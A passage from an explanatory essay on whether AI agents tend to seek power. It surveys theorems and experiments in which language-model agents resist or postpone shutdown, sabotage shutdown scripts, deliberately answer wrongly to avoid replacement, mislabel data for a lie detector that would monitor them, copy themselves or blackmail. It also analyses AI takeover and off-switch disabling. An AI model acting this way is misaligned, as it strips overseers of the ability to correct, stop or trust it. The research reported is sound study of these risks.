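In his May 2022 dissertation, Turner estimated about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. The note a year later that called the original result practically irrelevant to alignment was about the theorems and did not revise that forecast.

Turner's main reason is that the reward function is the agent's goal in the theorems, but in practice a training program uses it to adjust a neural network. After the network acts, the program computes a reward and changes the network's parameters so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. Turner and Tadepalli had already acknowledged in a footnote, citing an essay by Turner, that this training affects how the network behaves in new situations but doesn't ensure that it will try to obtain reward there.

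Suppose the cleaning robot earns reward for reaching the workshop, which is always on the left during training. It may learn to turn left. If it does, it would still turn left in a building with the workshop on the right, and knowing the optimal policy for its reward function would not help predict this.

Turner also stopped defending the focus on optimal policies. A critic had argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that studying it would give people worse intuitions about trained agents. Turner replied that a simplified case is a sensible place to start, and that an agent needn't be optimal to notice that staying on helps with most goals. Turner later called ignoring the critic's point a serious error, but still thought the theorems offered an interesting insight into agents that plan using goals of their own.

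Most replies to Turner's reassessment start from such goals. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Training could then be retargetable even if no agent pursued reward itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds a reason why training might strengthen unwanted goals. An agent with a misaligned goal could behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, so training would reinforce the misaligned goal that motivated the good behaviour.

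These replies seem right that an agent can have a reason to avoid being shut down without caring about its reward. But they apply only if the agent has learned a goal and pursues it in situations unlike its training. Turner's objection still applies to anyone who infers an agent's goal from its reward function.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to prove a result about learned goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal for which all its behaviour in training was optimal, which may not be the goal the developers intended. They call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set.

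Researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted everything it did. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose an agent faces a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to further new states. The rewards of these states had no effect on training, so we can reassign those rewards in any way and still have a training-compatible goal.

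The proof compares shutdown, which pays its reward once, with a state that the agent can visit again and again. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, discounted so that later visits count for less. Then

value of shutdown = γ × r(off)

value of the other state = γ × V × r(other)

If V is more than 1 and shutdown is at least as good as staying on, r(off) must be the larger of the two rewards. Swapping them then makes staying on better. If n states have a V above 1, each gives a different swap, so at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving out ties.

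A patient agent has more such states. If it can reach a room in k steps and stay there, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ), which is above 1 for any room within 22 steps when γ is 0.9, and within 459 steps when γ is 0.99.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, and some strongly affect the result, including the assumption that no reward is negative. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a single room, one step away, and both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the room's V is 10, so shutdown is better only 5 per cent of the time. If the rewards were uniform between −1 and 0 instead, the agent would receive the room's penalty repeatedly, and shutdown would be better 95 per cent of the time, even though the number of options is the same. This effect didn't arise in the hub example because the off state there gave its reward at every step.

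The proof also assumes that the agent never met the off state in training. If developers routinely shut the agent down during training, changing that state's reward may produce a goal that no longer fits the training data. Finally, the result describes a real agent only if training picks a goal at random from the training-compatible set, which raises the familiar problem with counting goals. CoinRun suggests that training is more selective. In the new levels, the agent kept running to the end, as it had in the old ones, although a goal that gave arbitrary values to everything in the new levels would also have fitted the old ones.

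### Staying on to finish a task

In the first experiments on shutdown in language models, researchers gave the models a task and then threatened to interrupt it. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues found that some models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *SurvAIval*. Stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced the sabotage for most models but did not eliminate it.

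Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a Palisade Research test environment where others had reported resistance to shutdown. The model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the investigators stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

This behaviour still has an instrumental explanation, because the model, like Omohundro's chess robot, had to stay on to finish its task. But the prompt supplied the goal, and one more sentence in the prompt was enough to override it. That is weaker than a general tendency to keep options open for whatever the model might want later. The experiment also fits one commenter's preferred description, that the model recognised the value of staying on but gave it less weight than an explicit instruction.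 In that case, further training might change how much weight it gives each.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much larger scale. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents partway through programming tasks and observed how each model responded. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. With 50 tasks from each source, six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, they ran 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from a trusted operator.

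The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and hid fake requests in files the agent would read during its work. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
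|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of genuine shutdown requests when it couldn't verify them, and almost all the fake ones. When signatures were available, it always complied. Distrust of unsigned messages may therefore explain much of the 23 per cent, which on its own could look like resistance to shutdown.

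The reasons that models gave support the same conclusion. On Terminal-Bench, models questioned whether the request was genuine in 39 per cent of failures, put the task first in 22 per cent, and mentioned that the work was nearly finished in 5 per cent. In 18.5 per cent of failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. None of the named categories concerns the model's own survival, although up to 17 per cent of failures fell under "other" and models gave no reason in about half of the failures on SWE-bench.

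Some failures depended on the wording of the request. One version told the model that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and must terminate. Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A message saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three settings. An agent that stays on only to finish its work would have no reason to continue after a cancellation, but this message was also a smaller request, since it didn't mention termination.

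But a signature did not prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

Models that recognise a test may behave better than they otherwise would. To see how obvious the tests were, Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the benchmarks and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave transcripts of real use. This makes it harder to attribute the low rate of failure on SWE-chat to models recognising a test, although nobody asked the tested models whether they suspected one.

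Biyani and colleagues acknowledge two larger gaps in the tests. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a stop request would get a perfect score. The tests also involved only goals given in the prompt, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it had acquired its own goal in training.

### What the agent stands to lose

Zhang and colleagues created situations where resistance was easier. A simulated person brings an agent a problem, and the agent learns from its tools that the right solution would get it shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent must report that its own dose checks are faulty, which will lead to its removal. The benchmark has 142 scenarios, and they ran 15 models through 6,944 episodes.

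In *SurvAIval*, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of episodes, and in 70 per cent of those the necessary step never happened. The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some cases agents exceeded their instructions, for example by cancelling a scheduled shutdown. A language model simulated the results of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. In 2024 experiments by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, agents copied themselves to another server when they learned of a planned shutdown.

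Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested in *ShutdownMod*, where it failed to comply with a signed request at most 1.1 per cent of the time. Perhaps this model resists shutdown when the decision is open but not when it receives a direct order. An agent that saw staying on as useful for almost any goal would have had a reason to resist in both tests, though it might have complied with the order because it expected resistance to fail.

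The headline figure covers a wide range of behaviour. It includes episodes in which the agent only hesitated or protested before complying, although 85 per cent of the cases were more serious. It also includes episodes in which the agent handed the decision back to the person, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43 per cent of its cases, and many people would want an agent to do that. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it usually agreed and then never did it. Zhang and colleagues note that some of this comes from limited ability, such as ending the conversation too early.

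Earlier studies disagreed about whether threatening a model with deletion changes how it behaves. For one model and prompt, Mia Hopman and colleagues found that removing the threat nearly eliminated scheming, while Jonas Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on rule-breaking shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues varied one feature at a time in 12 scenarios. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. Cases in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of episodes, but cases in which it cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was made less likely to fail without the agent, cases in which it cited the task fell by roughly half, and cases in which it cited its own fate did not change.

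An agent's stated reason for an action may not be its real one, so the best evidence comes from comparing what it does when the same decision has different consequences. One agent that took a short knowledge test gave deliberately wrong answers in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not. Another agent labelled transcripts to train a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts 21 per cent of the time when the detector would monitor that agent, and 7 per cent when the detector would monitor someone else.

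In other pairs, agents protected something besides themselves. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a cost cut would remove either the agent or an ordinary software tool, agents resisted more often when the tool was to be removed (64 per cent) than when they were (51 per cent).

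Wanting to finish the task cannot explain the agents' behaviour in the knowledge test, since the task was to answer correctly. The agents responded to what would happen to them. It is less clear whether they were keeping options open in the sense of the theorems. An agent that had worked out how much more it could do if it survived would behave like this, but so would a model that had learned from stories how an AI under threat of deletion acts. The agent learns from the scenario what it will lose, and that information is also a cue to act like the AIs in those stories. One model, gpt-oss-120b, referred to its own survival in its recorded reasoning in 4 per cent of episodes when the threat was only restriction, compared with 45 to 67 per cent in the other conditions.

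The result closest to Bostrom's list is that agents resisted most often when the right step was to give up resources (access or computing power). They resisted in 69 per cent of those episodes, and all 15 models did so at least sometimes. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. The result on resources is suggestive, but we can't tell from the rate whether the agents needed the access for their current work or were keeping it for later.

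Awareness of being tested does not seem to explain most of this behaviour. Two of the three models whose reasoning the team saved called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation, and telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68 to 60 per cent. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues had found a much larger difference: Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was an evaluation. But the model reached these conclusions itself, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways too. A model that believes it is being tested may also act as it thinks the test requires, in which case neither a high rate nor a low one reliably indicates how it would behave in real use.

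### Whether reinforcement learning strengthens the tendency

If better reinforcement learning makes agents more retargetable, as Turner and Tadepalli speculated, we might expect models to show more instrumental behaviour as this training continues. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released snapshots from successive stages of training. They used 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The prompts cover behaviours such as evading shutdown, making copies and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

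| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting level. More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5 per cent before reinforcement learning to 22.4 per cent after it, but Alparslan and colleagues tested that model only at those two points.

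The peak is the least reliable part of the curve. When a second model judged the same answers, it agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of them at step 200, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. Some prompts also ask for the behaviour they are meant to detect, so a model may score highly on them by following instructions. One, about sceptics who might disrupt a climate conference, tells the model to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

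The later decline is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking, but it may not bear much on the theory of retargetability. The rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem was correct, and extra resources or protection from shutdown would do little to help a model pass them. Changing which answers earn reward would not redirect such a model towards seizing servers. Training on long tasks, where an agent does better if it keeps its access and avoids interruption, would test the theory more directly. Alparslan and colleagues also measured only what the model wrote, and it may have stopped expressing power-seeking reasoning without losing the capacity for it.

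## When one agent's power reduces another's

An agent that keeps its options open takes power from people only if keeping some of those options leaves people with fewer of their own. The theorems can't show whether this happens, because they model only one agent.

### Power to and power over

Philosophers distinguish "power to", the ability to bring things about, from "power over", the ability to get others to do things they would not otherwise do. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales uses this distinction to find a gap in the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain in power is always another's loss.

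The argument that AI would disempower humans changes the meaning of "power" partway through. The prediction that AI systems will gain power comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns "power to", the ability to do things. POWER and Tarsney's sets of reachable lotteries also measure this kind of ability. But one agent can gain this ability without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the cured patients can do more too.

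Power over another person does not always leave that person worse off. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses this power to improve their skills and careers.

Repairing the argument requires showing that AI systems would gain illegitimate power over people, or that people would be worse off because of how AI systems acquire or use their power to do things. A new mining technology can increase the supply of metal for everyone, but an agent that steals metal or takes all the easily reached deposits leaves less for others. An agent may also make the physical world harder for people to live in.

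### Three ways for people to lose power

Bales separates three forms of human disempowerment, each of which can be mild or severe.

| Form | What people lose | A mild case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | An AI system employs people on good terms, purely for its own ends | AI systems force people to work |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, relationships and meaning | AI systems keep people away from a few dangerous technologies | AI systems take the resources people need to live |
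| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the decisions that shape civilisation | People run Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy | AI systems make all the important decisions, on Earth too |

For the sake of argument, Bales assumes that AI systems acquire a great deal of power and have no concern for human flourishing. He then asks what else must be true for people to lose power in each of these ways.

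Power over people could be useful to an AI system because people can work for it, and because people under its control can't shut it down or build a competitor. Whether this would be domination depends on what makes power illegitimate. By a strict standard, an agent with power over people dominates them unless it uses that power for their benefit. By a looser standard, it doesn't dominate them if they benefit, whatever the agent's aim. An AI system that paid good wages to further its own ends would fail the strict standard but might meet the looser one. Bales prefers the strict standard, but adds that the benefits still have to be weighed against the harm.

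Some philosophers count the ability to control people as domination, even if no one uses it. On this view, AI systems that ran the world's armies and economies would plausibly dominate humanity even if they never gave an order. Bales largely accepts this but focuses on power that AI systems actually exercise.

Both motives for controlling people depend on the AI having an intermediate level of ability. A weak system can't control people, while a very strong one might have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Bales calls this intermediate range the Goldilocks zone. The zone may not exist, since any system able to overpower humanity might be too capable to need human labour or fear human resistance. Even if it does exist, a system that passed through it might leave people alone afterwards. The argument for domination is most straightforward if force would serve the agent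 better than trade.

Whether an agent would incapacitate or disenfranchise humans depends heavily on the scope of its goal. A stock-trading system whose goal is to advise on a particular trade within the next minute needs few resources and has little reason to direct civilisation. If its goal were instead to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no time limit, it might work people as hard as it could, suppress even slight interference, and never stop acquiring resources.

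An agent can take resources without controlling anyone. It could have reason to do so even if people posed no threat and had nothing to offer, so this route to disempowerment doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. Bales adds that many systems with narrow goals could together have a similar effect, much as locusts can strip an area of vegetation.

People can be disenfranchised and still live well. Bales imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources and run their own affairs, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. The AI systems might leave humans these resources because they care a little about people, or because people have weapons that are destructive enough, and secure enough against a first strike, to make Earth not worth taking. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this would count as disempowerment, because he finds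 it hard to separate that question from how bad the outcome would be.

Tarsney distinguishes three reasons for expecting a catastrophe if a superhuman agent pursues power. The loss of human power might be terrible in itself, the agent might use its power for a goal that ruins the world for people, or it might gain power by killing or enslaving them. In the galaxy case, only the loss of power remains, and people lose a say over places they have never controlled.

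Extinction would plausibly end human influence too. Disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives would make fewer of the decisions.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if one accepts the assumptions of writers such as Bostrom, who envision AI systems that are far more capable than humans and have goals of enormous scope. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and regards the question as unsettled.

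### When everyone can have absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and more than one person can have it at once. In his example, a group of people order a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's.

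The example works because Tarsney asks what one person could do while everyone else's dispositions stay the same. If two people insisted on different toppings at once, at least one would be disappointed. A stricter notion of power is what a person can guarantee whatever the others do. Under that notion, two people can't both have absolute power, because if one can guarantee olives, nobody else can guarantee a pizza without olives.

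Tarsney suggests that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. One agent can then have the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it.

How much one party loses depends on how much their goals conflict and on what they share. Suppose Ann and Ben share a heating system with three settings, and each values every setting at a random number between 0 and 1. Ann controls the system, so she always gets her favorite setting, which is worth 0.75 to her on average.

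| How Ben's values relate to Ann's | Ann's average | Ben's average | Ben's average if he were in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Exactly opposed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Ben can lose something even if Ann isn't hostile. If their values are unrelated, he averages 0.25 less when she controls the system than when he does. But if nobody had controlled the system before Ann, and its setting had been random, Ben would have averaged 0.5 already and would lose nothing when she took control. If each had a separate system, both would average 0.75 whatever they wanted. So an agent with goals unrelated to ours would harm us mainly by taking control of things we now control, or would otherwise have come to control.

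### The off switch

A person's ability to shut down a machine creates a direct conflict over options. While the shutdown button works, the operator can guarantee that the machine stops, so the machine can't guarantee that it will keep running. If the machine disables the button, it gains that guarantee and the operator loses the ability to stop it. The conflict exists even if neither would ever choose to use the option.

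How much the veto affects the robot's return depends on when the operator would use it. The patient cleaning robot has γ = 0.9 and receives a reward of 1 per step in the workshop and 0.6 per step when off. Going to the workshop gives a discounted return of 8.1. If the operator presses a button that switches the robot off for good just before it enters the workshop, the return is 0.6 × 8.1, or 4.86.

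If the operator presses the button at random one time in ten, the robot can expect 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 4.86 = 7.776. This is 0.324 less than it could expect with the button disabled, so it would disable the button if doing so took no extra steps. If disabling it takes one extra step in the corridor, the robot can expect only 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and it does better by leaving the button alone. It would take the extra step only if the chance of a press were more than one in four.

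Suppose instead that one time in ten the workshop has a fault that would leave the robot there with no reward. The robot can't see the fault, but the operator can, and presses the button only when there is one. The robot can again expect 7.776 with the button, but only 7.29 without it. The operator presses the button as often as before, but it is now worth 0.486 to the robot.

An agent has a reason to resist a human veto if it expects people to use the veto against its goal, and a reason to protect the veto if it expects people to catch its mistakes. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a human veto lowers an agent's prospects for every goal in a broad class. The claim covers only agents that see no corrective value in oversight, and Clark calls it "nearly analytic" once its conditions are stated.

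The operator's loss is also smaller than the disempowerment of humanity. Someone who can no longer use the button may still be able to cut the power to the building, and others might stop the robot in other ways. To disempower humanity, an agent would have to block every important way people could stop it, including by building a rival system.

### An agent with no interest in people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, study conflict over resources with a model that divides the universe into regions. Each region has a state, and at every time step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources and some produce them. Resources can include matter, energy, and technology, such as the means to reach a distant region. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and follows the strategy with the highest total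 utility across regions.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state the region could be in. Such an agent might seem likely to leave the region alone. Frank Tipler, for example, has argued that powerful AI systems would ignore humanity because resources are so abundant.

In the model, however, the agent can use one region's resources in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action that may need resources to get started but pays them all back and yields something extra, as solar panels do with energy. They then prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from a region if three conditions hold:

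- The agent is indifferent to the region.
- The region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent can spare from its plans elsewhere.
- The resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any resources from the region.

To prove this, suppose the agent can reach a total utility of at most 10 elsewhere without the region's resources, and 13 with them. The region contributes the same utility whatever happens there, so any strategy that takes nothing from it falls at least 3 short of the best one.

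Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. The agent still extracts resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst possible states. With the same numbers, the agent takes the resources if that difference is 2. If the difference is 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the region as it is.

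The agent may also spare the region if extraction would use at least as many resources as it yields, or if the agent couldn't use the extra resources elsewhere. But if extraction leaves the agent's total unchanged, at least one optimal strategy still extracts, because an agent indifferent to the region has no reason to avoid harming it in that case.

Even an agent that cares about a region may not want what the region's inhabitants want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy model called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, permanently destroying it, to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may care more about some regions than others.

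Suppose the agent's favourite region is 0000, and people live in another region and want it to stay as 1001. With only its favourite region to draw on, the agent can burn two 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it is indifferent to the people's region, it burns all four bits there to get four 1s in its own. If it also wants 1s in the people's region, it no longer treats those bits merely as fuel, but in every optimal strategy that region still ends up with at most one 0.

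Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that a powerful agent would be unlikely to leave humanity alone unless it had the right goals. They expect it to trade with people only as long as it gained more from trade than from taking what it wanted. They also argue that better resources elsewhere would not protect Earth, because the agent could use both. Earth's resources include sunlight, which delivers on the order of 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land, and the energy stored in plants and other living matter, which averages about ten times that amount per square metre.

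The argument against Tipler is sound within the model, but it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the agent can act in every region at every time step, so working on Earth never keeps it from working elsewhere. The second is that only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer. An agent with limited attention, or one that discounts later rewards as the cleaning robot does, might do better to start with the richest source and never reach the others.

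People also appear in this model only as part of a region's response, which the agent can predict, and not as agents themselves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model doesn't properly handle competition with agents of similar power, and that real regions have no sharp boundaries. Tarsney adds that a result with such specific assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to a general claim about instrumental convergence.

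In his 2022 dissertation, Turner argues informally for the conjecture that optimal policies would gather resources at others' expense. An agent with $1 million and two years can bring about many more final states than one with $1,000 and two months. An agent with nearly all the world's resources could bring about more still, so Turner speculates that optimal policies tend to seek nearly all of them. Resources are finite and people want them for other purposes, so such policies would conflict with human interests. That conflict is hard to dispute if an agent wants nearly everything. But even if more resources would let an agent reach more final states, it doesn't follow that the agent would want to spend the time and effort needed to get them.

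### POWER in games with several players

None of these arguments measures how much people could still do after the agent had taken its share. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* proposes a measure for several agents at once, which Stavrianos developed under Turner's supervision. Power is harder to measure in this setting because what one agent can achieve depends on what the others do. For example, someone working on a team project can achieve almost any goal for it if their teammates follow instructions, but very little if their teammates sabotage the work.

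Stavrianos therefore defines POWER relative to the strategies that the other players are following. Each player first receives a type, which determines what that player wants, and then all players choose their actions at the same time. A player's POWER is

POWER = E[max over actions of the expected reward, given the other players' strategies]

where E is the average over the types the player might have.

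In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if others lose. The main theorem shows that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least that total. It equals the total if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

Rock, paper, scissors is a simple case. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the two players' rewards always add up to 0.

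| Strategies | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann always plays rock, Ben plays at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both play at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both players always play rock, either could win every time by switching to paper. They can't both win, but each player's POWER is calculated as if the other will keep playing rock. This is why the sum of their POWER can exceed the total payoff, and why everyone in the pizza example can have absolute power.

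When Ann switches from always playing rock to playing at random, her POWER stays at 0, but Ben's drops from 1 to 0 because he can no longer exploit her mistake. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as players improve. If humans and AI systems were in a constant-sum game, people would have fewer mistakes to exploit as the AI systems became more competent.

The proof compares each player's POWER with the reward that player actually expects. POWER is the reward the player would expect from the best available response, so it can't be lower. The players' expected rewards add up to the constant, so their POWER adds up to at least the constant, and equals it only if every player is already playing a best response.

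One commenter thought this formalized something obvious, since better play in a zero-sum game always leaves opponents with fewer good options. Turner replied that the proof was valuable because it used the same kind of measure as the single-agent theorems. Turner had also wrongly expected the players' total power to stay constant whatever strategies they used.

A larger limitation is the assumption that the game is constant-sum, which means that the players' goals are exactly opposed. A result based on this assumption can't establish whether the goals of humans and AI systems would be opposed. For example, a nuclear war could be terrible for both, and a new source of energy could be good for both.

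Stavrianos suspects that, at the other extreme, players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as if everyone else were trying to help them. This can't be true for every equilibrium, because agents can limit each other's power even when they want exactly the same thing. Suppose meeting at the park is worth 2 to each of two friends, meeting at the café is worth 1, and not meeting is worth nothing. If each expects the other to go to the café, each has a POWER of 1, although both would have 2 if they coordinated on the park.

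The definition also counts other people's help as part of a player's power. When Ann controls the heating and Ben has identical values, he has a POWER of 0.75 even though he can't touch the controls. By this measure, people whom AI systems looked after perfectly would have a great deal of POWER even if they had no say in anything. A theorem about POWER could therefore fail to capture disenfranchisement.

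The definition also leaves out the power an agent gains by committing first. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Because the definition takes everyone's strategy as given, it can't represent the advantage of making an opponent adapt.

### Unrelated goals

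A misaligned AI system's goals might well be unrelated to human goals without being opposed to them. In *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems*, a 2022 post, Harris extends POWER to reinforcement learning agents that share an environment, including a pair that represents a human and an AI. Harris distinguishes agreement about final goals from agreement about instrumental goals. In Harris's simulations, agents with unrelated final goals tended to have conflicting instrumental goals, and they competed unless the experimenters made the agents' final goals more alike.

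This result is closer to what the argument about AI needs than one about exactly opposed goals, but how much the agents conflict must depend on what they share. In the heating example with unrelated goals, Ben lost 0.25 when the agents shared one system and nothing when there were two. Harris also considers the human–AI setup a useful model of the long run, but not really of the period leading up to it.

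Turner's dissertation, completed a few months before Harris's post, repeats the 2021 paper's admission that there is no formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers others. It lists the question as future work and describes the research with Stavrianos as an initial step. It mentions experiments in which an agent that minimised a human's empowerment (roughly, how many states the human could reach) acted as an adversary, while agents that maximised it were helpful. These agents' goal was to lower or raise the human's empowerment, so the experiments don't show whether agents with other goals would lower it as a means to those goals.

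Tarsney also left the question open in 2025. A theorem that settled it would have to assume that the agents' goals are unrelated or partly shared, because assuming exactly opposed goals means assuming the conflict. It would also have to allow one agent's activity to create options for others, as the cancer researcher's does.

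## Whether removing humans would reduce an agent's options

People can create options for an AI system as well as take them away. If an agent would have fewer options in a world without people, its tendency to keep options open would give it a reason to leave people alone. Gallow raises this possibility after showing that an agent with randomly drawn desires tends to favour choices that allow more choices later.

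### Gallow's counterargument

Gallow starts with an argument that his own result might seem to support. People could destroy the agent, so the agent may get to make more choices in a future without people. An agent biased towards having more choices would then be somewhat more likely to eliminate people.

He thinks this conclusion is hasty, because other agents who deliberate tend to force decisions on those around them. A machine that lives among people has to decide how to answer their requests, whether to keep its promises to them, and what to do when they change their minds. None of these decisions would arise on a planet without people. Contingency plans that lead to human extinction may therefore contain fewer choice points (situations in which the agent has to choose) than plans that keep people alive. If so, the bias towards plans with more choices favours keeping people alive.

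The bias is also towards choices that allow more options later, rather than choices that guarantee them. Killing people might protect the agent, and so make it more certain to go on choosing, without giving it more options.

The agent slightly prefers acts that leave less to chance, but this may not favour human extinction. Gallow finds it unclear whether a world without people would be easier to predict. Even if it would be, getting there could leave a lot to chance, since the agent's plan might depend on how people respond. Suppose that leaving people alone leads to one of four equally likely histories, while attacking them provokes one of nine equally likely responses, each followed by a perfectly predictable future. On Gallow's measure, where 1 means certainty, leaving people alone scores 1/2 and attacking them scores 1/3.

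A commenter on a draft of the paper argued that fewer agents would mean a more predictable world. Gallow replied that even a foolproof plan for eliminating people could leave more to chance than the alternatives, because it might have to adapt at each stage to what people did, and people may be harder to predict when someone is trying to kill them. Another commenter objected that people are not random, and are no different in this respect from any other physical system that is hard to predict or control. The first commenter agreed, but thought that a world with fewer agents would still tend to be more predictable.

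Who is right depends on what the agent cares about. If it cares about the whole course of history, the uncertainty of a struggle with humans is a reason not to start one. But if it cares only about the state of the world a million years later, and its plan is certain to succeed, the struggle creates no uncertainty about anything it cares about.

Gallow does not conclude that the agent would spare people. He told the commenters that he had no sense of how these biases would interact, or which would be larger in real decisions. He also repeated his warning that a bias towards an act does not make the act likely.

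### Russian roulette

Gallow imagines a game of Russian roulette to show that an action can make more choices possible without guaranteeing them. An agent can take a safe exit, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again.

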